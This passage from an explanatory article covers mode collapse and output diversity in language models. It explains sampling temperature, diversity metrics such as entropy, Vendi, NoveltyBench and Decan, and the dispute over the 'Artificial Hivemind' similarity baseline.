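# Eliciting and Measuring Novelty in Language Model Outputs, and the Problem of Mode Collapse

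## What novelty, diversity and mode collapse mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It picks almost every word partly at random, so it can continue the same text in many different ways. Yet many chatbots, when asked for a joke a hundred times, repeat the same few. This is an example of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on one or a few possibilities when many would be acceptable. Other examples are giving everybody the same "random" number or the same idea for a research project. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because the question has only one acceptable answer.

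Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that post-trained models give less varied outputs than the base models they are built from. They add that this weakens any method that relies on sampling many different attempts at a problem.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the softmax step with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words.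 Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

Instead of drawing at random, the program could always take the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding and note that it produces generic, repetitive text, and the same text each time it gets the same prompt. With plain random sampling, by contrast, each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that the program draws one often enough to produce weird sentences.

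The usual compromise is temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and 0.1 raises it to .95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 flattens the four words' probabilities to .27, .26, .24 and .23. Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the tokens' scores without changing their order. It acts on one token at a time, regardless of what the whole answer will be.

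The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences in token probability compound. If a model gives each token of a fifty-token reply a probability of .99, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 will reproduce that reply word for word in about six draws out of ten. At .90 per token, it will do so in about one draw out of two hundred.

### What post-training does

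Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training covers the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to such judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

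Many pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule that marks each completion right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may also include a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes divergence from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

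Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage, shows how much data each stage can involve. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the base model's main training run used 6 trillion tokens. The version that reasons step by step then went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts.

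### Different, new and good

People who call a model "uncreative" may mean that its answers are all alike, that they are all old, or that they are bad. These are separate complaints, about diversity, novelty and quality. Ten copies of a joke that nobody has told before are novel but have no diversity, while ten different jokes that everybody knows are diverse without being novel. Quality is separate from both, since ten strings of random words would be diverse and novel but worthless. A new joke may also not be funny, and old jokes have often survived because they are.

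Diversity is a property of a set of answers to the same prompt, so a single answer can't show it. A reader who sees one copy of the new joke can't tell that the other nine are identical. Novelty depends on how an answer compares with some body of earlier work, and quality depends on how well it serves a purpose.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden says creative ideas must be new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, so far as anyone knows. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative and P-creative,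 but it is not H-creative because Shakespeare made the comparison first.

The distinction carries over imperfectly to language models. *Macbeth* is almost certainly in the training text, so a model that produces the knitting image is not in the girl's position. For a model, "new to its maker" would have to mean something like "absent from the training text and from the prompt". The prompt matters because, as Boden allows, the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had fed her the pieces in conversation. "New in history" means absent from all earlier work, which nobody can search completely. An idea that someone published after the model's training data ends may be new to the model but not new in history. Novelty here therefore always means distance from a *stated* body of earlier work, such as the training text or the published papers in a field.

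Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea may surprise because it is statistically unlikely, because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or because it had seemed impossible. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so it directly produces at most the first kind. Boden compares random combination to shaking marbles in a bag, where the result has value only if some intelligible link connects the marbles that end up together.

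### Entropy, effective number and embedding similarity

Entropy measures how uncertain the next answer is. If the different answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. In *Entropy and diversity*, an article for ecologists, Lou Jost explains it as the smallest number of yes/no questions needed, on average, to identify a sampled item. Identifying one of eight equally common jokes takes three questions, and identifying one of sixteen takes four.

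Jost objects to treating entropy as if it were diversity, which is like using a sphere's radius in a formula that requires its volume. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, yet the entropy rises only from 3 to 4 bits. The remedy is the effective number, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy as the observed mix. It equals 2 to the power H when the entropy H is in bits, or e to the power H with natural logarithms. Suppose a model tells one joke eight times out of ten and two others once each. The entropy is 0.92 bits and the effective number is 1.9, so the three jokes are about as varied as an even mix of two.

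All this assumes that somebody has already decided which answers count as the same. Matching words isn't enough to decide this, because two tellings of one joke may share few words. Embedding similarity avoids sorting answers by hand. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors: the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, which is very high, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The result depends on the embedding model, since some capture meaning and others capture style.

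An effective number and an average similarity can disagree because they measure different aspects of diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) uses an older division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). The effective number reflects variety and balance but not disparity, so ten knock-knock jokes count as much as ten jokes from ten different genres.

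The Vendi score accounts for how similar the answers are. It computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of a suitably scaled table of similarities between all pairs of answers, then converts that entropy to what *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes as the effective number of dissimilar elements in a sample. Two answers score 2 if their similarity is 0, but only about 1.1 if it is 0.96, because the second answer then adds almost nothing.

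### Where the phrase came from

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generators, in particular generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell those images from real ones. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and real data usually have many. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator that produces samples from only some of the peaks when it should cover them all. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator produces several pictures of the same dog from different angles. In toy experiments, the generator produced samples from one peak until the discriminator learned to reject them,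 then switched to another.

The term "mode collapse" came to be used for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the company Conjecture. It compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much taller peak at 97. When janus rewrote part of the reply about bugs and let the model continue, the text often returned to the same closing sentence, in one case word for word. Janus calls such endings "attractors" and had not found corresponding ones in the base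 model. The tuned model still gave varied answers to some prompts.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus later added a correction at the top saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. This undermined the title's explanation but not the post's observations. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, notes that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and finds more collapse in it than in models trained with RLHF. The episode is a warning about inferring a cause from a model's outputs, since dozens of knowledgeable people had discussed the behavior with janus for months without questioning the assumption about RLHF.

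That follow-up defines mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in entropy. This is close to the definition used here, but a model can spread probability across many possible next words and still end up telling the same joke. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore separates the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs.

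### Model collapse is something else

Almost the same abstract appears on the website of the research group EleutherAI under the title *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Model collapse is different from mode collapse. It is a decay over several generations of models, each of which learns from text that its predecessors produced. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early phase, in which the model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from a late phase, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less.

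When each model learns from the previous model's outputs, diversity falls partly because of sampling error. If an expression has a probability of one in ten thousand and the next model learns from five thousand samples, the expression will more likely than not be missing from them. In the simplest mathematical version of the process, each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, so an expression that drops out once can never return. After enough repetitions, only one output remains.

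Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is in practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, one of which other researchers sometimes call "mode collapse". They argue that many prominent results assume developers discard all earlier data at each generation, which real developers do not do. They still take the loss of rare material seriously. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

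Mode collapse doesn't require such a loop. It can appear in a single model, and anyone can look for it by asking the model the same question repeatedly. The two overlap when developers fine-tune one model on another's answers, as in the SFT stage of Olmo 3, but one round of copying is far from the runaway process in the theory.

### The order of work

Someone who wants more original or more varied answers should first decide which of the two they need. A novelist who needs one fresh plot cares about novelty and quality, and may not mind if the model would offer the same plot again tomorrow. A team searching for ways a system could fail needs its hundred suggestions to differ from one another. The next step is to measure novelty or diversity across many answers to the same prompt under fixed settings, because a general impression from a handful of samples is not enough. The last step before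 intervening is to work out whether the narrowing is in the wording or the ideas, and whether it comes from the prompt, the sampling settings or the model's training.

Misdiagnosing mode collapse can lead to a fix that doesn't work, such as raising the temperature. Several people suggested this to janus because they thought the collapse was only the effect of a lower temperature. At 1.4, the output changed little. At 1.9, it stayed close to the stock reply but soon became incoherent.

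Suppose, for example, that the stock token is 99 times as probable as one sensible alternative and a billion times as probable as each of 50,000 nonsense tokens. At a temperature of 1.9, the stock token is still 11 times as probable as the sensible alternative, but the nonsense tokens together are nearly as probable as the stock token. Changing the prompt worked better for the random numbers. When janus had text-davinci-002 simulate a Python interpreter, their distribution became relatively flat.

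## Counting how many different answers a model gives

Measuring diversity takes six steps: choosing prompts that have many good answers, fixing the sampling settings, drawing several answers to each prompt, deciding which answers count as the same (the source of most problems), computing a score, and checking the score against human judgment.

### Collecting the answers

A prompt is suitable if different people would answer it in many different ways. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 such prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") and opinions ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected the requests that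 allow varied answers, and its choices matched the researchers' on 85% of a sample of 100. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that the benchmark's simple prompts often produce short answers with little room to vary, and adds longer tasks such as extending a film synopsis.

The settings include the temperature, any rule that excludes improbable tokens, and the format of the answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to "pick a word", first in a plain one-word reply and then in JSON, a data format that programs exchange. With JSON, the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across 31 prompts, JSON and XML made the models' pooled answers more alike, two other data formats had no reliable effect, and plain square brackets slightly increased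 the variety. A test in a chat window may therefore overstate how varied the same model's answers are when it is used inside other software.

Each answer should come from a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers is no longer answering the same prompt. The number of answers, k, also has to stay fixed. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, ten draws will include the rarest one only about 65% of the time and contain 2.5 different answers on average. A hundred draws will almost always contain all three. NoveltyBench uses ten answers at temperature 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used sixteen at 0.6, so their raw counts aren't comparable.

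### Deciding which answers are the same

One-word answers are easy to count. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. A program converted the replies to lower case, removed punctuation, merged plurals and variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus", and then looked for exact matches. Parikh had used embeddings instead in a pilot with free-form answers. Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier in that pilot, but its answers differed from the other models' mainly in length and formatting. When Ernie had to reply in one word, at least one other model also gave each of its answers.

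Exact matching is useless for stories or advice, so Zhang and colleagues use functional equivalence, which treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but an appendix gives 71.0%, with the same value for a second accuracy statistic. With only 100 test pairs, an observed 79% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 86%.

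To form groups, a program takes the answers in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group for which the classifier reports a match, or starts a new group if there is no match. Classifier mistakes make low counts too high and high counts too low. If the classifier got one pair in five wrong at random, ten versions of a single idea would form about two groups on average, and ten completely different ideas would form only about five and a half. Real mistakes can't be quite like that, since some models' average scores fall outside this range. But a difference of a few tenths between two models might still come from the classifier.

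### Scoring ten answers

Suppose ten answers to one prompt fall, in order, into the groups A A B A C A A A B A. NoveltyBench's first score, distinct, is the number of groups, here 3, so the single C counts as much as the seven A's. The modal share, the fraction of answers in the largest group, is 70% and doesn't depend on how the other three answers are grouped.

The effective number of answers takes all the shares into account. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.16 bits, so the effective number is 2 to the power 1.16, or about 2.2.

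Ecologists group all these scores into one family, the Hill numbers, given by (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). The higher the order q, the more the common answers dominate the result. At q = 0 the formula counts groups and gives 3. As q approaches 1 it gives the effective number, 2.2. At q = 2 it gives 1.9, and as q approaches infinity it approaches one divided by the modal share, or 1.4. A low order suits someone looking for rare ideas, and a high order suits someone worried that every user will get the same advice.

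None of these numbers reflects quality. NoveltyBench's second score, utility, does, by imagining a user who reads the answers one at a time. After each answer the user asks for another with probability p, called the patience, which the benchmark sets at 0.8. An answer earns its quality score u, from 1 to 10, if it starts a new group, and nothing if it repeats an old one:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

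Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first, third and fifth answers start new groups, and their weights are 1, 0.64 and 0.41. If every answer has a quality of 8, the sum is 2.05 × 8 = 16.4. Multiplying this by the fraction in front, 0.224, gives a utility of about 3.7. Ten different answers of the same quality would have a utility of 8.

Unlike the other scores, utility depends on the order of the answers. The same ten answers would score 4.4 if they began A B C, and 2.4 if all the A's came first, then the B's, then the C. When the answers are drawn independently, their order is random, so utility is informative only when averaged over many prompts.

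### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them released in 2024. The scores below are averages over all 1,100 prompts.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
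| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Most large models gave about two or three distinct answers out of ten, while four small ones gave more than five. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers, but its utility was low because many of them were poor. The researchers conclude that larger models in a family are often less diverse. This holds across all three sizes of Gemma 2, but GPT-4o was slightly more diverse than GPT-4o mini, and the largest Llama model was more diverse than the 70B one.

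For comparison, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 handwritten prompts. Because they all worked or studied at one institution, they consider the variety in their answers an approximate lower bound for people in general. Most models still gave less varied answers. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, the eight people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five sample replies from GPT-4o were three versions of "Silver Mist", one "Luna Cascade" and one "Luna Mist". All five of its car recommendations were the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while the eight people named eight different cars.

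The public NoveltyBench leaderboard has listed distinct scores exactly 1 higher than the paper's for every model, with identical utilities. A December 2025 rerun of the benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, supports the paper's scores. GPT-4o mini's distinct score was 2.62 in the rerun, 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the leaderboard. Its utility was 3.55 in the rerun instead of 3.11 because a different model graded quality, so utilities are comparable only when the same model does the grading.

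All these models are now outdated, and the most useful figures for 2026 models come from other tests. In the plain-reply condition of the JSON experiment, Parikh drew four answers to each prompt. The 44 models averaged about 1.7 different answers. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.2 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 1.3, while Hermes 4, a more lightly tuned model, averaged 2.8. One-word questions leave less room for variety than NoveltyBench's prompts, but most of these averages are close to the minimum of 1.

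Parikh's later census, which includes models up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, mainly scores how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of other models, rather than how many different answers it gives. When asked to name a cheese, Fable 5 chose gouda in all eight runs. This answer was unusual because other models mostly chose cheddar, but Fable 5 showed no diversity across its own runs.

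*UnpredictaBench* (2026) gave models about 40 items to shuffle and counted how many different items each run returned. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 37 and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B averaged 31, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25 or 26 in their worst runs. This test is narrower, since it measures omissions and repeats within a run, but small models again did better.

### Measures that need no groups

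Several older measures avoid the problem of grouping answers. The simplest, Distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of such sequences. "How about Silver Mist" and "How about Silvermist" contain five two-word sequences, four of them different, so Distinct-2 is 0.8 even though both answers suggest the same name. Distinct-n also falls as answers get longer, because long texts have to reuse common phrases. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different sequences by the number expected from random draws. For C draws from V equally likely sequences, that number is V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]. The correction removes much of the effect of length, but paraphrasing an answer can still raise the score.

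Mean pairwise distance uses embeddings. It averages 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

distance = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over pairs i < j

In the worked example, 23 of the 45 pairs contain answers from different groups. If answers within a group are identical and answers in different groups have a similarity of 0.5, the mean distance is 0.26. The mean distance does not show how the answers cluster. Ten answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas have a mean distance of 0.56. Ten different answers, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the others, have a mean distance of 0.50, although most people would call them more varied.

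The Vendi score ranks those two sets the other way round, at 2 and 5.3. It is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/k and K is the table of pairwise similarities. If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares, so the worked example scores 2.2, the same as its effective number. With a similarity of 0.5 between groups, it scores 1.9. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so users can again choose how much rare answers count. The score's weakness is that small differences add up, so ten paraphrases of one idea, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the others, score 1.6.

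Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures by building data sets that differed in only one respect, such as the number of topics, and checking whether each score moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used of these measures, but several others did better on variety, balance and disparity alike. Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and summarizes its structure, did best overall. But each data set had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for ten answers to one prompt.

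Contradiction scores depend on a classifier that labels one text as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. The simplest version subtracts the number of implications from the number of contradictions and divides by the number of pairs. This can distinguish "accept the offer" from "reject the offer", which share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. But two retellings of a story can contradict each other just because the hero's name has changed, and wrong answers contradict right ones. Karouzos and colleagues found that the score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when they stopped a model from reasoning before it answered, which they attribute to more varied mistakes. On contested social questions, they could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

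### Predicting each answer from the others

In *I've Seen How This Goes* (June 2026), Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng measure diversity using prediction instead of embeddings or groups. They give a base model the prompt and then all the answers, one after another. Earlier answers make the next one easier to predict if the answers are alike, but help very little if they are diverse.

The researchers measure surprise in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. For the k-th answer rₖ to a prompt, it is

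aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | prompt, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (length of rₖ in bytes)

The Decan score starts with aₙ, the surprise per byte of the last answer once the base model has read the others, averaged over many random orderings so that no answer gains from its position. Random gibberish would score very high on aₙ alone, because earlier gibberish doesn't help the model predict more of it. The score is therefore C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h) is a coherence term and h is the average surprise per byte when the base model reads each answer on its own. If h is 1 bit per byte, C is 0.5. A tenth answer with a surprise of 0.8 bits per byte after the other nine then gives a score of 0.40, and one with 0.2 bits per byte gives 0.10.

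On artificial sets, the Decan score partly worked as intended. With the base model Qwen2.5-3B, pure noise scored 0.05, ten versions of one answer scored 0.09, and a coherent set with three kinds of answer scored 0.19. But a scrambled version of such a set scored 0.29, apparently because the coherence penalty was too weak to offset the extra surprise. With the older GPT-2, the coherent set scored higher than the scrambled one, at 0.26 against 0.19, so the score depends on the base model as well as the answers.

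The researchers also tested Decan on sets of short texts that crowd workers had written to be either varied or repetitive. On the largest collection, which covers three tasks, the best cut-off on the Decan score sorted 72% to 85% of the sets correctly, compared with 83% to 90% for a sentence-embedding measure. Distinct-n sorted about 74% correctly on each task, which was better than Decan on two of the three. The researchers chose Decan's formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so these results may overstate its accuracy.

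A later test on the open model Olmo 2 avoided that problem. On 150 prompts, the average score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.28 after all post-training. Because surprise per byte depends on length, the researchers cut the answers to each prompt to a common length, and they dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because the answers were too short. Decan is promising as a second measure for someone who can run a base model, but the evidence so far doesn't justify using it in place of embeddings.

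### When the measures disagree

Word-level and meaning-level measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with its fully trained reasoning version on creative-writing prompts. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, out of a possible 16. The trained model told more similar stories with a richer vocabulary, so EAD alone would have suggested a large gain in diversity. In the Olmo 2 test, however, Khoriaty and colleagues found that EAD and embedding distance both agreed with the drop in Decan.

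The choice of measure should depend on how repetition would affect the user. For names, numbers and other short answers, exact matching with an effective number takes little compute and is hard to game. For research ideas or possible failures of a system, functional equivalence comes closest to measuring whether each new item adds anything. Contradiction scores suit questions on which people take sides, provided that someone reads a sample of the contradictions. Distinct-n and EAD suit an editor who wants fewer repeated phrases. Embedding measures are convenient for comparing many models on long texts, as long as the answers have similar lengths and formats. Researchers can also group answers by choosing a cut-off for embedding similarity, but they disagree about where it should be.

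Reporting several measures reduces the risk of relying on a poorly chosen one. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) used five kinds of measure, including a language model's ratings of how different each pair of answers was and the embedding distance between short outlines of the answers. Using outlines removes much of the answers' wording from the comparison.

The final check on any measure is to have people label sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt as same or different, without knowing which model wrote them. At least two people should label each pair. If they often disagree with each other, the definition of "same" needs more work before any score can mean much.

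## Choosing what to compare a model's variety with

Whether an average similarity of 0.8 between a model's answers is high depends on how similar the answers would be if the model were not repeating itself. This reference value is called the null baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so the null baseline is well above zero. Calling answers "homogeneous" means little unless the baseline is stated. A dispute over one large study shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline.

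### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how repetitive models are on the open questions that real users ask. They took queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4o pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers. The main experiment used 100 of these. More than 70 models each answered every query 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. This top-p setting limits sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

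The researchers then compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A single model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, though these figures don't measure the share of content the models had in common. Some answers did match word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

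The 79% covers the 25 models in the main paper, mostly the largest or strongest of their families. The figure is about 70% across the full list in the appendix, which includes many small models. Individual models range from 92% for Qwen-Max to 20% for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, so small models were again more varied. Rewording the query made little difference. With 30 queries and four paraphrases of each, the average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings.

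The paper's most prominent example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models to two dimensions and plotted them. They reported just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They called the overall pattern an Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could make human thought more uniform in the long run.

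The baseline was pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole pool, usually to different queries. Their similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2.

### How similar are two different ideas?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that that baseline is too easy to beat. It might pair a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same query would be more similar than that, even if two people with nothing in common had written them.

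Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, with answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They used answers from 43 models, provided by Jiang and colleagues. For 50 queries, they grouped the answers with a clustering algorithm and compared answers from different groups. This is partly circular, since the groups come from the same embeddings as the similarities. For 15 of the queries, they therefore also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per query and assign each to one idea, without using embeddings. The two methods gave nearly the same median similarity, 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with Claude's assignments.

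The table sets these values beside the original ones. All of them come from the same embedding model.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same query, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same query, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same query, same model | 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |

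A similarity of 0.8 looks like near-total convergence against a baseline of 0.11, but like a moderate excess against a baseline of 0.7. The least similar pairs of models are barely above the level for different ideas, so they may not be converging at all, although the two studies used somewhat different sets of queries and models.

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same query had a similarity above 0.8. That is still two to three times the share among the different-idea pairs, which was between 20% and 32% depending on the sorting method. The ratio is rough because the 61% comes from answers by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. Jiang and colleagues also call the 61% a share of pairs, but their other charts count queries by average similarity, so it may be a share of queries instead.

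An average similarity of 0.8 also doesn't show how the answers cluster. A model could score 0.8 by dividing its answers evenly between two ideas, with a similarity of 0.9 within each idea and 0.7 between them, or by always giving the same idea in looser paraphrases.

No single similarity threshold works for every query either. The typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one query to 0.90 for another. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a random same-idea pair scored higher on similarity than a random different-idea pair only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

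The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because models wrote all the answers in it. If models use similar phrasing when they write about the same topic, different ideas will score as more similar, and the baseline will hide part of the homogeneity it should help to detect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, since pairs from one model scored 0.111 and pairs from two models 0.109, but whether it matters within a topic is unknown. The baseline's level also depends on how finely someone divides the ideas. If "time is a river" and "time is a stream" count as different, the similarity of "different" ideas goes up.

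### The river and the weaver

To check the claim about two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used Claude Fable 5 to list everything each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

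They repeated the exercise on 2,150 answers from the original study, and the river appeared in 90.2% of them. The next most common image was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. These answers come from the 43 models whose outputs Jiang and colleagues shared, not the same set as the 25 models in the published plot, but neither collection shows any sign of a second main idea. The plot was a poor guide because two dimensions kept only 18% to 19% of the variation in the 43 models' embeddings.

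Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant image with a long tail of rarer ones. This corrects the earlier description, but it hardly makes the models look more original. Much of the tail comes from answers that list several metaphors for the user to choose from, and only five of the 15 models gave such answers. Of the 37 images in the new data, 26 appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.9, just under the 2 that two equally common clusters would give.

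The tail matters more for choosing a remedy. If models can already produce other images, changing the prompt might be enough to bring them out, and rewording the request did raise several measures of diversity in the same study.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran three clustering algorithms on the embeddings. On the original answers, the algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. At coarser settings, two of the algorithms found two clusters each. On smaller samples matched in size to the new data, those two found between one and three clusters. This evidence is weaker than the labels because a cluster of embeddings is not necessarily an idea. Reading what the answers compare time to is a more direct test.

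Time was also an unusually favorable example. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics before collecting any data and had Claude Fable 5 assign one idea to each of 100 answers per topic. Only "change" had more concentrated answers than time. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time, compared with 23% of those about nature, and the effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature.

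Even the river's dominance may not be a fault of the models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a hundred people given the same request might mostly do so too. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of the models' answers, but they didn't ask anyone to write answers. They also asked people how many reasonable answers each query allowed. About 35% of the ratings were "more than 20" and 19% were "fewer than 3". The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.80 on queries that at least one person rated "more than 20", and 0.84 on the rest. Models' answers apparently vary only slightly more when people think a query allows many answers, but these ratings don't measure how many different answers people would actually give.

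### Eight models out of 25

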